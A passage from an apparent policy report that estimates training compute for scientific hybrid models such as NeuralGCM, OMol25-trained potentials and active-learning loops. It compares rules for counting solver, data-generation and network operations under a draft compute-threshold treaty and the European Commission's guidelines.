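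The estimate for the 0.7° model is probably much too high. Its 25,000 updates used 16 forecasts each, or about 1,800 simulated years in total. The finished model simulates 7,300 days of weather per day of running on a single TPU core. Counting a core as a chip, running all those forecasts forward once would take about 91 chip-days. The training took 5,376 chip-days, 59 times as long. For the 2.8° model the ratio is four, which is about what a forward pass, a backward pass and some recalculation should take. Most of the extra time at 0.7° probably went on exchanging data between the 16 chips that shared each forecast, and on loading weather data. If the training computation at 0.7° was also only four times that of the forward runs, the estimate would fall to about 4 × 10^21, below the threshold.

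### Successors since 2025

Later projects use the same method in different ways, which changes what an officer would have to count. In *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.8° version directly on satellite measurements of rainfall. Earlier hybrid models learned from high-resolution simulations, but this version needs no separate simulation to produce its training data. It outperformed the ECMWF ensemble on medium-range rainfall forecasts.

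*KPPax* (2026) applies the method to atmospheric chemistry. The researchers trained a network to correct an emissions inventory, first on its own and then through the chemical solver, and the second stage improved the result. A campaign like this uses both ordinary training and training through physics to update the same weights, and the two stages need very different amounts of compute per update.

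*One2N* (2026) builds a 0.07° forecasting system around the published 0.7° NeuralGCM. It keeps NeuralGCM's weights frozen, even though the surrounding code could calculate gradients.

### How much of an update belongs to the network

Let S be the operations in the solver's part of one step and F those in the network's forward pass. An update over K steps then takes about

c × K × (S + F)

operations per example, where c covers the backward pass and any recalculation. If the solver does nine times as much work as the network (S = 9F), counting only the network gives a tenth of the total.

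Suppose the oceanographer rewrote the ocean code in this form and ran it on all 256 chips, with S = 9F. The hardware formula gives 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP a day for the whole job. The training passes the Monitored Threshold on the first day if the solver's compute counts, and on the tenth day if only the network's does.

Using a single c for both the solver and the network is a simplification. The solver's backward pass takes about as much compute as its forward pass, while the network's takes about twice as much as its own forward pass, so the total is closer to K × (2S + 3F). With S = 9F, the network's share rises from a tenth to a seventh.

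NeuralGCM's actual ratio of solver work to network work is less extreme. Kochkov and colleagues report that one network call takes about 1.5 times as much compute as one solver step. The program takes five solver steps per call on the two coarser grids and eight on the finest, so the network accounts for about 23% of the forward work on the coarser grids and 16% on the finest. Applying these shares to the hardware estimates lowers the ensemble version from 1.1 × 10^22 to 2.5 × 10^21, well under the threshold, and the 0.7° model from 6.4 × 10^22 to almost exactly 10^22.

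The case for counting the solver's operations is that they are part of the calculation that changes the weights. If the program left out the ∂solve/∂u₁ term, it would compute a different, probably worse, update. Um and colleagues' cylinder results support this, since the same architecture became almost four times more accurate when it trained through the solver instead of on stored runs. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run also supports counting the solver, because it covers a process that optimises parameters, and the solver is part of that process.

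Counting only the network also creates a risk of evasion, because somebody has to say which operations belong to it. NeuralGCM's core and its network both spend much of their time on matrix multiplications, so an inspector could not tell them apart from the chips' activity. A developer could hide training by labeling some layers of a network as a solver. Even honest labels may have to change. *Learning vertical coordinates via automatic differentiation of a dynamical core* (2025) describes how scientists could replace a physics code piece by piece until all of it is learned. A network-only count would rise with each replacement, even if the program did no more arithmetic than before.

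The case against counting the solver's arithmetic is that the solver's equations are fixed, and computing them adds nothing to the broad abilities that the thresholds are meant to limit. If the oceanographer halved the time step, S would double, but the network would gain no weights, no new kinds of data and no skills outside ocean modeling. Um and colleagues gained accuracy only in correcting one type of flow.

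Counting the solver's computation would also penalise the better training method. Training on longer forecasts made NeuralGCM more stable, but each extra forecast hour adds solver steps. A group close to the threshold could go back to training on stored data to stay under it, and end up with a network more likely to crash.

The number format makes the penalty worse. Scher and colleagues count operations either as performed or as their half-precision equivalent, whichever is higher, so each operation in a 64-bit solver would count as four. With S = 9F and a 16-bit network, the solver would count as 36F and the network would be 1/37 of the total. NeuralGCM's core avoids most of this increase because it runs in 32 bits, with some of the matrix multiplication in 16.

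The argument against counting the solver's computation is stronger if the threshold is meant to measure general capability, since nobody has shown that training through a fluid solver makes a network more general. The argument for counting it is mainly about verification, and would weaken if inspectors could check the network's share of the computation independently. They could time one solver step and one network call on a single chip, but they would need to run the user's code.

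### Weather forecasting and calibration

A backward pass through a solver can serve purposes other than training a network. Weather centres have long used the same mathematics to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, a task called data assimilation. In one common method, 4D-Var, the program starts from a recent forecast and runs the model forward over a window of several hours. It compares the result with observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations, carries the mismatch back through the model, adjusts the starting state and repeats the process. A second term in the error keeps the new state close to the earlier forecast.

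Without the network, the two-step example becomes u₂ = solve(solve(u₀)), and the program needs

dE/du₀ = ∂E/∂u₂ · ∂solve/∂u₁ · ∂solve/∂u₀

This is the same backward pass, but it ends at the starting state u₀ instead of at θ. The output is an estimate of the weather at one moment, which the centre uses for its next forecast. If the forecast model were a trained network, the gradient would still pass back to the starting state, through the network's layers, and the weights would not change.

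Calibration adjusts constants in the equations, such as the strength of small-scale mixing in an ocean model. *Towards fully differentiable neural ocean model with Veros* (2025) explores calibration in Veros, an ocean code that can run on JAX. Most climate models use programming languages that cannot produce gradients automatically. Their developers usually tune the constants by hand or by running many trial simulations, as Sarauer and colleagues did with 15 settings in ICON.

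Some forecasting research now adds a neural network to data assimilation. *Online model error correction with neural networks in the incremental 4D-Var framework* (2022) introduced a version of 4D-Var that estimates a network's weights along with the state of the atmosphere, and tested it on a simplified model. The network corrects the forecast model's errors. *Development of an offline and online hybrid model* (2024) moved the method to ECMWF's full forecasting system. The researchers first trained the network on stored data, then used 4D-Var to keep adjusting it. This significantly reduced temperature errors in the stratosphere at all lead times.

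*Batched NN 4D-Var* (2026) continued this work with a newer version of the ECMWF system. The researchers trained the network offline on data from 2017 to 2022, trained it further with observations from 2024, and tested the forecasts on 2025.

In the 2024 experiments, adding the network's weights to the quantities the assimilation system adjusts turned the job into a training run, but the job took about as long as before. If a treaty counts every operation on the gradient's path, almost the whole weather analysis becomes training, but if it counts only the network's operations, training is a small fraction of the job.

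### Applying the MIRI definition

The draft's definition of a training run describes parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", such as weights and biases. Neither a starting temperature over the Atlantic nor a mixing constant fits that description. This also weakens the reading that tuning ICON's 15 settings could count as training.

| Job | What the program adjusts | Training run under the draft? |
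|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Network weights | Yes |
| Ordinary 4D-Var | The starting state of a forecast | No |
| 4D-Var with a network | The starting state and network weights | Yes |
| Calibration of Veros | Constants in the ocean model | Probably not |
| NeuralOGCM | Constants in the ocean model and network weights | Yes |
| Learned vertical coordinates | The layout of the model's vertical levels | Only if a network represents the layout |

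*NeuralOGCM* (2025) trains an ocean model's physical constants and a correcting neural network together, using the same error. Updating the network's weights makes this a training run, but the draft is unclear about whether the computation used to adjust the constants also counts. One backward pass produces the gradients for both, so there is no separate calibration to subtract.

Calibration is only "probably" outside the definition because an inspector could regard a hybrid model as one deep network with some fixed layers. Information passes from the network to the solver and back hundreds of times, and on this reading a mixing constant does affect how it travels. Drafters could rule this out by explicitly excluding the starting state and physical constants, provided that no network weights change in the same calculation.

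They should be careful about using the gradient itself as the test for what counts as training. *Sounding the Black Box* (2026) is about training networks inside simulators that run only forward. Ensemble Kalman methods, one family used for such simulators, run many copies of the simulation with slightly different weights and move the weights towards the values that best match the observations. The draft's definition covers this because it includes search methods as well as gradients. But a rule that counted only the operations on the gradient's path would give a count of zero, however many simulations the update needed.

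## Simulations that produce training data, once or in a loop

Many scientific neural networks learn from simulations that finished weeks or months before training began, often on another machine. The training job then includes none of the solver's arithmetic, and no gradient runs from the network back to the solver, but the network could not have learned without the solver's results. Anyone writing a rule for counting training compute has to decide whether to include the solver's operations. That decision is harder when the network selects which simulations to run.

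### The OMol25 data set

Chemists use density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations for electrons, to calculate the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. The computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, which in practice limits DFT to a few hundred atoms. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a neural network that predicts the same energies and forces from the positions of the atoms. Berkeley Lab, a U.S. national laboratory, says that such networks can be as accurate as DFT and 10,000 times faster if they are trained on enough good DFT results.

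*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of more than 140 million such results. The molecules contain up to 350 atoms and cover 83 elements. The calculations took 6.6 billion CPU core-hours, nearly all on servers in Meta's private cloud that would otherwise have sat idle. Berkeley Lab, which led the project with Meta, says this is more than ten times the computing behind any previous data set of this kind.

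The team reports core-hours but no operation count, so a conversion needs an assumption about speed. A server core that runs at 2.5 GHz and does 16 operations per cycle in 64 bits has a peak of 40 × 10^9 operations a second. Quantum-chemistry codes usually run far below the peak. At a tenth of it, the total is

6.6 × 10^9 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^9 ≈ 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The true figure could be several times higher or lower. The MIRI draft counts a 64-bit operation as four, which raises the estimate to 3.8 × 10^23.

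### The cost of training on it

*UMA* (2025) presents a family of interatomic potentials from Meta, trained on 459 million examples from OMol25 and four other data sets. The medium-sized model, UMA-M, was trained on 128 H200 GPUs for 14 days in a 16-bit format, then fine-tuned on 256 of them for another 14 days in a 32-bit format. The two stages total 129,024 GPU-hours, the same figure given in *DPA4* (2026), which presents a rival family of potentials. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the hardware formula at 50% utilisation gives 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

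That figure is based on 16-bit arithmetic for the fine-tuning. An H200 can do only about 67 × 10^12 operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and using that peak for the second stage lowers the estimate to 8.7 × 10^22.

The largest DPA4 model is smaller than UMA-M and was trained on OMol25 alone. Its training took less than a tenth of UMA-M's compute, or fewer than about 13,000 GPU-hours.

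| Computation | Assumed speed | FLOP as performed | FP16-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMol25 calculations | 10% of 64-bit peak | 9.5 × 10^22 | 3.8 × 10^23 |
| UMA-M | 50% of 16-bit peak throughout | 2.3 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| UMA-M | 50% of 16-bit peak, then 50% of 32-bit peak | 8.7 × 10^22 | 9.7 × 10^22 |
| Largest DPA4 model | 50% of 16-bit peak | under 2.3 × 10^22 | under 2.3 × 10^22 |

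Producing the data therefore took at least four times as many operations as training the DPA4 model. For UMA-M, the two totals are too close to tell which is larger, and the table leaves out the operations used to produce its four other data sets.

The estimates for the networks are probably much too high. *UMA* gives a formula for its own architecture, in which a training step takes about 270 operations per parameter for each atom. (The language-model formula, with atoms in place of tokens, would use only six.) The first stage of UMA-M's training made 2.08 million updates on batches of about 44,000 atoms. The model has 1.4 billion parameters, but it keeps 32 variants of some layers and blends them for each molecule, so only about 50 million are active at a time. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP for the stage with the active parameters and 3.5 × 10^22 with all of them. The lower count is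 right if the program blends the variants before multiplying them by the data, and the higher one if it blends them afterward. On the lower count, the chemistry took almost 80 times as many operations as this stage of training.

Comparing electricity use depends less on utilisation. If a CPU core draws 5 watts and a GPU with its share of the server draws 1.3 kilowatts, the DFT calculations used about 33 gigawatt-hours and UMA-M's training used about 0.17 gigawatt-hours.

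The uncertainty affects whether the MIRI draft would prohibit UMA-M's fine-tuning. The draft bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning alone comes to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP at the 16-bit peak, which the draft would prohibit, and 1.0 × 10^22 at the 32-bit peak, which it would only monitor. If OMol25's calculations counted as training, they would be about ten times the Monitored Threshold, or 38 times in FP16-equivalents, before any network was trained on them. They ran on ordinary processors, which the draft's rules on clusters of AI chips may not cover.

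Several networks can use the same data, so counting the data's FLOP with the network also requires deciding which network. *Zatom-2* (2026) uses a subset of four million examples from OMol25, together with a million from a collection of materials data. Levine and colleagues trained several baseline models of their own. If every model's count included all the FLOP used to produce the data, ten groups that trained on OMol25 would together report 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP for chemistry calculations that Meta ran only once. Counting only the share of the data each group used would assign about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP to the four-million set, but someone would have to record the FLOP used to produce each data set.

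### One turn of the loop, step by step

Most of the 140 million calculations in OMol25 started from structures that the team chose in advance. Active learning instead uses the current model to choose which simulations to run next. It suits chemistry because each DFT calculation takes a lot of computing time and a long simulation passes through many nearly identical arrangements of atoms.

DP-GEN, a software package published in 2020, set a widely used pattern for interatomic potentials:

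1. Train several networks, typically four, on the same small set of DFT results. They differ only in their random starting weights.
2. Let one of the networks drive a long simulation of the moving atoms. Each step is cheap because the network replaces DFT.
3. Compare the forces that the networks predict for each arrangement the simulation visits. Close agreement suggests that they have already learned this kind of arrangement. Very large disagreement usually means that the simulation has drifted into something physically impossible. The arrangements in between are the candidates.
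4. Run DFT on a sample of the candidates.
5. Add the new results to the training data and train the networks again.
6. Repeat until the exploration turns up hardly any candidates.

Other early systems changed parts of this cycle. DeepDriveMD, from 2019, trained an autoencoder on simulations of proteins, used it to pick out unusual shapes, and started new simulations from them. Colmena, from 2021, dropped the fixed rounds, so simulation and retraining overlapped. Alsaadi and colleagues mention ROSE, current software that runs simulations in active-learning loops to build and refine surrogates. They also argue that such loops will matter for scientific foundation models, large networks meant for many tasks in a field.

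Making OMol25 also involved one turn of a loop. Levine and colleagues trained three networks on about half of the data from each of three areas of chemistry. They ran short simulations with these and an existing network, then picked arrangements at random from the simulations for further DFT calculations. This was meant to add more varied structures and cases where the networks behaved badly. Producing a data set that looks like a one-off product can therefore involve training runs.

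An inspector who takes any backward pass as a sign of training can misclassify the whole second step of the cycle, exploration. Many neural-network interatomic potentials predict only the energy and obtain the forces from its gradient with respect to the atoms' positions. Simulating with such a network therefore requires a backward pass at every time step, although no weights change. Training it requires a second backward pass through the first, according to *DPA4*.

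### Melissa with a choice of simulations

The Melissa framework normally draws its simulation inputs at random. *MelissaDL x Breed* (Dymchenko, Purandare and Raffin, 2024) adds active learning without splitting the work into rounds, which would cause pauses. Its method, Breed, periodically uses the errors already computed during training to find past simulations on which the network did worse than the average for their batch, and draws new inputs close to theirs. It replaces only the inputs of simulations that the launcher has not yet submitted, and keeps some inputs fully random so that no region goes unexplored.

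In a small test, the network predicted the temperature at 64 by 64 points on a plate, training on 800 simulations of 100 time steps each. Breed selected more plates whose starting and edge temperatures differed strongly, and the network overfitted noticeably less than with random inputs. The team calls the results preliminary. The largest network tested had about 275,000 weights, so one pass through all 80,000 samples took about 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP, which an H100 at peak speed would do in a fraction of a millisecond.

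Cesar and colleagues replaced Breed's simple sampling in 2026 with a diffusion network, a type of network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. In their system, OGAS, it works as follows:

1. For each training sample, the program records the simulation's inputs and a difficulty score based on the surrogate's error.
2. The diffusion network trains on these pairs, beside the surrogate, until it can produce inputs that match a requested score.
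3. When Melissa needs new simulations, the program asks the diffusion network for inputs with above-average difficulty. It still draws a share of them uniformly at random.
4. Another small network learns to tell past inputs from random ones. The program uses its answers to correct for regions that earlier rounds sampled too often.

The team tested this on three equations that describe chaotic flows and chemical patterns, with up to 308 inputs per simulation and surrogates of 2.3 million to 184 million weights. Each run was limited to 10,000 simulations, with 56 running at a time on two processor cores each. Two copies of the surrogate each received 18,000 updates over 3 to 4.5 hours. Each copy used one A100 GPU, and the networks that choose the inputs used a third A100.

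Compared with random inputs, OGAS reduced the surrogate's worst error by a factor of 1.64 on average and the spread of its errors by 1.66, but raised its mean error by about 3%. The team trained all the methods for the same number of updates and says it cannot conclude that OGAS shortens training. The results are therefore evidence that OGAS handles hard cases better, not that it saves compute. The team also deliberately used solvers that need little compute, and the same gains have yet to be shown with a compute-heavy simulation, where choosing inputs well would matter most.

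OGAS lengthened the run by 0.2%, against about 10% for a competing approach that stopped every 1,000 simulations to rank 5,000 candidates. The overhead is much larger under the hardware formula, because OGAS chooses simulations on a third GPU. With the 300 × 10^12 operations a second that the European Commission assumes for an A100, the two surrogates' GPUs come to 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP in 4.5 hours, and the third GPU adds 2.4 × 10^18, or about 50%.

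If the solvers' 112 cores ran for the full 4.5 hours at the speed assumed for OMol25, they performed about 7 × 10^15 operations, a thousandth of the GPUs' total. All the experiments for the paper, including preparatory ones, took about 15,000 GPU-hours and 785,000 core-hours. If an inspector counted the whole study as one training run, the GPU-hours would come to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, four-fifths of the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold. A single run takes less than a thousandth of that.

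### What a loop does to the count

A made-up campaign shows the range of possible totals. A chemist wants a potential for a molten salt and runs ten rounds of a DP-GEN-style loop. In each round, each of four networks trains for 8 hours on its own H100, exploration takes 16 H100-hours, and 300 DFT calculations take 50 core-hours each. The chemist keeps one network at the end. At 50% utilisation, an H100-hour is 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

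| What the rule counts | H100-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The kept network's last training | 8 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| That network's training in all ten rounds | 80 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| All four networks in all ten rounds | 320 | 5.7 × 10^20 |
| The same plus the exploration | 480 | 8.5 × 10^20 |
| The same plus the DFT calculations | 480 and 150,000 core-hours | 8.6 × 10^20 |

The first and last totals differ by a factor of 60, and the scheduler's log is no use for choosing between them. It contains 3,000 short DFT jobs, 40 training jobs of 8 hours each and some exploration, but has no record linking the network that the chemist published to the other 39 training jobs.

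The DFT calculations add only about 0.25%, although they would occupy a thousand cores for six days, because at nominal GPU speeds one H100-hour counts for as much as 124,000 core-hours. The order could reverse if the potentials train at 1% of the GPU's peak, as the lower count for UMA-M implies. In that case the DFT would outweigh the last training of the kept network many times over.

The answer also depends on how the chemist retrains. If the networks start from scratch in every round, the chips work for 80 hours, but only the last 8 produce the final weights. If the networks instead continued from their saved weights and needed only 2 hours in each round after the first, the kept network would have trained for 26 hours, all of which contributed to its final weights. A rule that counts only the training behind the final weights would therefore give the 80-hour campaign less than a third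 of the count it gives the 26-hour one.

Fine-tuning jobs can be a small part of that history. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) describes networks that learn first from less accurate calculations that need less compute, then from accurate ones. Pre-training takes 15 to 16 hours on an A100 and fine-tuning about half an hour, so an officer who saw only the fine-tuning job would miss 97% of the GPU time used to train the network. Ensembles multiply the total. The paper's 450 networks took about 1,900 GPU-hours, or 10^21 FLOP at the Commission's rate, about 120 times as much as one pre-trained and fine-tuned network.

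The MIRI draft's definition of a training run includes all of these trainings, but it leaves open which of them form a single run. There is a stronger case for grouping the earlier networks in a loop than for grouping the 90 climate networks that Lin and colleagues trained for comparison, because each round's networks in a loop select the data for the next round. A drafter could define one run as all the training that shares saved weights, or as all the training whose results a program used to choose data for the final network. The second definition is broader and harder to evade, but it requires records of which network chose which simulation.

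### The European rules on generated data

The European Commission's guidelines, written with language models in mind, define training compute in two ways. For most general-purpose models, the count includes only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. To decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class above 10^25 FLOP, the developer adds up all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include in this total.

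The wider definition comes with specific instructions:

| Compute spent on | Treatment in the cumulative count |
|---|---|
| Forward passes that generate synthetic data the public cannot access | Included, with the passes for discarded samples |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or starts from | Included |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | Left out |
| Training auxiliary models, such as value functions and reward models | Left out |
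| Research that improves the model only through lessons people learned | Left out |
| Training a parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one | Left out |

In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 samples counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten.

These rules apply only to general-purpose models, so they don't cover interatomic potentials or ocean surrogates. The Commission also excludes a model trained only to play chess or video games, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP. But these provisions are the most detailed official text on the subject, and a treaty drafter may well borrow them.

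Some of the instructions are easy to apply here. The networks that choose inputs in OGAS resemble auxiliary models, since they help to train the surrogate and the user does not need them afterwards. The European approach would exclude their GPU from the count, whereas the MIRI draft's definition would include it. The spare networks in a DP-GEN loop are less clearly auxiliary. They serve an auxiliary role by revealing disagreement, but any of them could equally have become the final product.

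The exemption for lessons learned by people is a poor fit for active-learning loops. When a chemist studies a failed network and designs a better one, the first network's compute isn't counted. In an active-learning loop, a program applies the lesson by selecting data, so the general rule that everything contributing to capabilities counts seems to include the compute from earlier rounds.

### Whether the solver's operations count

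The Commission's wording does not settle how to treat a physics solver. The Commission counts "forward passes", and a DFT code or fluid solver has none in that sense because it has no trained weights to pass data through.

The purpose of the provision can support counting the solver. OMol25's results are artificial examples that a computer generated for training, and the explanatory text refers to synthetic data generation without mentioning networks. The reason for counting discarded samples also applies to simulations. If a scientist runs 100 simulations and trains on ten, all 100 were necessary. Excluding solvers would also create a strange boundary. If the oceanographer generated training data with the ordinary ocean code, the count would be zero. If the oceanographer then sped up the code by replacing one of its formulas with a frozen network, the network's forward passes would count,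 so the total would rise even though the work took less computation.

The opposite reading depends on what the generated data contain. When a language model writes training text, the new model can inherit abilities that took a great deal of compute to produce, so leaving out that text would hide part of how the new model became capable. DFT results, by contrast, contain information about molecules, at whatever precision the chemist's computing resources allowed. A finer grid would add operations without making the network more general, as would a shorter time step in the differentiable ocean code.

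Training data can also come from measurements, which is another argument for excluding the simulation. A network can learn sea temperatures from satellites or from a simulation, and nobody proposes to count the satellite's electronics. The two sources are also hard to separate. NeuralGCM was trained on historical weather data from a forecast model that a weather centre corrected with observations, a process called data assimilation. Counting the forecast model's computation would add part of the centre's forecasting work to NeuralGCM's total.

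In that case the exemption for public data would remove both the weather records and the OMol25 calculations from the count, since both are public. The Commission exempts public data because synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That worry is sensible for text on the web but does not apply to OMol25, whose origin and core-hours are on record. In science, a better reason for the exemption is that it prevents ten groups from each reporting the same chemistry calculations.

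The exemption depends on timing, however. The first UMA models were trained on a preview of 76 million OMol25 calculations, before the rest was ready and before the papers on two of the other data sets had come out. The data were apparently private when training started and public soon afterwards. The guidelines do not specify which date matters. If it is the start of training, a developer could have to report 10^22 or more operations used to generate chemistry data that anyone could download a month later.

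A literal reading leads to an odd result for the molten-salt loop. It would count the forward passes that the chemist's network makes during exploration, because they generate private data, even though the campaign discards nearly all the arrangements it visits. It would not count the DFT calculations, which produce the energies and forces that the network learns from.

The MIRI draft gives some support for distinguishing one-off data sets from loops, because its definition covers a process that optimises parameters. Meta's idle servers were not optimising anything when they calculated most of OMol25, and the results would have been just as useful to chemists who never trained a network. In a loop, the solver runs a particular case because the training program selected it, so the solver is easier to regard as part of the process. A weakness of the distinction is that a developer could instead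 run the simulations in advance with random inputs, using more of them to reach the same accuracy. This would increase the solver work but lower the count.

### Reinforcement learning in a simulator

Reinforcement learning ties the solver even more closely to the network. A policy, the network that is to learn a task, chooses an action, and the simulator calculates what happens. In the EXARL framework, for example, the policy picks temperatures for simulated polymers. A typical cycle has these steps:

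1. The policy receives the state of the simulated system and makes a forward pass to choose an action.
2. The simulator advances by one step and returns the new state with a reward, a number that measures success.
3. After many steps, a second network, the value function, estimates how much reward each state usually leads to. The program can then tell which actions turned out better than expected.
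4. The program updates the policy to make those actions more likely, and updates the value function to improve its estimates.
5. It usually discards most of the old experience and collects more with the new policy.

Unlike OMol25, this data set cannot be published in advance, because its contents depend on what the policy does. The exemption for public data therefore rarely helps.

Suppose a policy and a value function each have a million weights and use each weight once per pass. One simulator step takes 10^9 operations, the program trains on each step's data four times, and training takes 10^10 simulator steps in total.

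| What the rule counts | Operations per simulator step | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the policy | 2.4 × 10^7 | 2.4 × 10^17 |
| The same plus the policy's choices of action | 2.6 × 10^7 | 2.6 × 10^17 |
| The same plus the value function | 5.2 × 10^7 | 5.2 × 10^17 |
| The same plus the simulator | 1.05 × 10^9 | 1.05 × 10^19 |

The Commission's narrower definition gives the first row. Its cumulative definition, read literally, gives the second row, because the policy's choices generate private data and the value function is an auxiliary model. Including the simulator multiplies that total by 40.

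The boundary problem is worse here. If the developer replaced the simulator with a frozen surrogate that needs 10^7 operations per step, the surrogate's forward passes would count as data generation. The cumulative total would rise from 2.6 × 10^17 to 3.6 × 10^17, although the job would do about a seventeenth as much arithmetic. A developer near a threshold would therefore have a reason to keep the slower code.

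The case for counting the simulator is stronger here than for a stored data set, because every update depends on the simulator's response to the policy's latest actions. The argument against counting it is the same as for DFT. Excluding the simulator would also leave out only a small share of the operations in the cases where the thresholds matter most. Companies train language-model agents in environments made of ordinary software, such as a web browser or the tests for a computer program. Running a browser for a few seconds takes far fewer operations than running the large model to process the page and choose an action.

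Some environments contain another large model, for example one that plays a customer or grades the agent's answers. Excluding everything outside the agent would then leave out a substantial part of the computation in the kind of training that the drafters want to limit. The Commission's text covers the simulated customer, whose forward passes generate training data. It is less clear whether the text covers the grader, because the exemption for reward models mentions the compute used to train them but not the compute used to run them.

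## Choosing a rule for counting the learning component

A treaty that limits training compute has to specify which of a coupled job's operations go into the total. Drafters have five main options:

- The whole job: every operation counts, whichever program performs it.
- Parameter updates only: the count covers the forward and backward passes that change the network's weights, and the adjustment itself.
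- The gradient path: the count covers every operation that the gradient passes through, including the physics solver if the simulator is differentiable.
- Updates plus data generation: the count also includes the operations that produced the training data.
- The running total: the count adds up the training of one model across all the jobs that worked on it.

The running total only determines which jobs to add together, so a drafter who chooses it still has to pick one of the other four counts for each job.

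### One job under each rule

Suppose the oceanographer wins a larger allocation of 2,000 H100s for ten days. The ocean code runs on 1,980 of them in 64-bit arithmetic. It sustains 6.7 × 10^12 operations a second on each chip, about a tenth of the H100's peak for 64-bit matrix arithmetic. The other 20 chips train the network in 16 bits at 3.96 × 10^14 operations a second, or 40% of their peak. Ten days are 864,000 seconds, so

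updates = 20 × 864,000 × 3.96 × 10^14 ≈ 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP

simulation = 1,980 × 864,000 × 6.7 × 10^12 ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

The whole job takes 1.8 × 10^22 operations. The ocean code occupies 99% of the chips but performs only 63% of them, because 64-bit physics runs much more slowly than 16-bit training.

The table also shows a version of the job with 200 training chips and 1,800 simulation chips. The oceanographer could run either version as ten campaigns over a year, each a single job that starts from the weights the previous one saved.

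| Count (FLOP) | 20 training chips, one campaign | 20 training chips, ten campaigns | 200 training chips, one campaign | 200 training chips, ten campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | 6.8 × 10^21 | 6.8 × 10^22 | 6.8 × 10^22 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| Whole job, operations as performed | 1.8 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 7.9 × 10^22 | 7.9 × 10^23 |
| Whole job, FP16-equivalent | 5.3 × 10^22 | 5.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
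| Capacity ceiling | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

The gradient-path count equals the count of updates here because the gradient stops at the data. If the oceanographer made the ocean code differentiable and trained through it, with the same total arithmetic, the gradient-path count would rise to roughly the count for the whole job.

Adding data generation also brings the count up to the whole job, since all the ocean output goes to the network. That is hard to justify if the oceanographer wanted the simulation anyway to study currents. Dividing the simulation in proportion to the results the network used does not work either, because each time step depends on all the earlier ones.

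With 20 training chips, one campaign needs no approval under the MIRI draft if only updates count, but it does if the whole job counts, because both whole-job totals exceed the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. An officer who mistook the capacity ceiling for a count would conclude that the draft bans the job.

With 200 training chips, every count exceeds 10^22. The FP16-equivalent total also exceeds 10^23, the level at which the draft bans further training of an existing model.

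When a project runs ten campaigns, the counting rule has to settle which jobs belong to one run. With 20 training chips, the updates pass 10^22 during the second campaign. With 200, they reach 6.8 × 10^23 over all ten. The draft allows this total with approval if the ten campaigns are one long pre-training run. If the first campaign is pre-training and the other nine are post-training, those nine come to 6.2 × 10^23, about six times the post-training limit. If whole jobs are counted in FP16-equivalents, the ten campaigns pass 10^24, so the draft would ban them under either reading. Apart from the ceiling, none of the totals comes near the European threshold of 10^25.

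### Converting between number formats

The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. In the MIRI text, Scher and colleagues use the higher of the raw count and its FP16 equivalent. With 20 training chips, the whole job counts as 1.8 × 10^22 operations under the European clause and 5.3 × 10^22 under the MIRI clause.

The two clauses give the same count for formats of 16 bits or fewer and differ only for 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which physics codes use more than language models do. If the oceanographer trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit, the same 20 chips would do 1.4 × 10^22 operations in ten days. Conversion to half precision would halve that figure, but the MIRI clause uses the higher number, so the training would exceed the Monitored Threshold under both clauses.

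Counting one 64-bit operation as four 16-bit ones assumes that the size of an operation is proportional to its number of bits. Total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in American export controls, is also weighted by bit length. Koopmanschap and Barten list it among the possible units for a threshold.

Converting by hardware speed gives a different factor, because an H100 does 16-bit matrix arithmetic about 15 times as fast as 64-bit. With that factor, the job with 20 training chips comes to 1.8 × 10^23, ten times its raw count. A drafter who wants to convert has to write the factor into the text, because using 15 instead of 4 moves this job across the 10^23 threshold.

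The best evidence favours counting operations without converting for numerical precision when the count is used to judge capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations. Counting each 32-bit operation twice would therefore exaggerate the network's gain in capability.

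The same study departs from equal counting for networks with one-bit weights. Based on the energy each operation uses, it proposes replacing the 6 in the language-model formula with as little as 0.16, which would cut the count by a factor of 38.

The MIRI clause has the different advantage of preventing disputes about number formats. A developer cannot lower the count by switching to a coarser format, and a treaty inspector can apply one rule to chips of any design. In scientific computing, however, the clause multiplies the count for the part of the job that doesn't train the network. This hardly matters if a treaty counts only parameter updates, since most training already uses 16 bits, but if it counts whole jobs or gradient paths, the clause can affect the total more than the learning does.

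### Comparing the five rules

| Rule | Can the operator compute it? | Does splitting or merging jobs change it? | Does it follow capability? | Burden on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole job | Roughly, from the scheduler's log | Yes, in both directions | Poorly, because more physics raises it | Heavy |
| Parameter updates only | Yes, if training has its own chips | Splitting the training lowers it | Fairly well when the data are fixed in advance | Light |
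| Gradient path | Only with the user's code | Splitting the training lowers it | Poorly in differentiable simulators | Heavy for differentiable simulators only |
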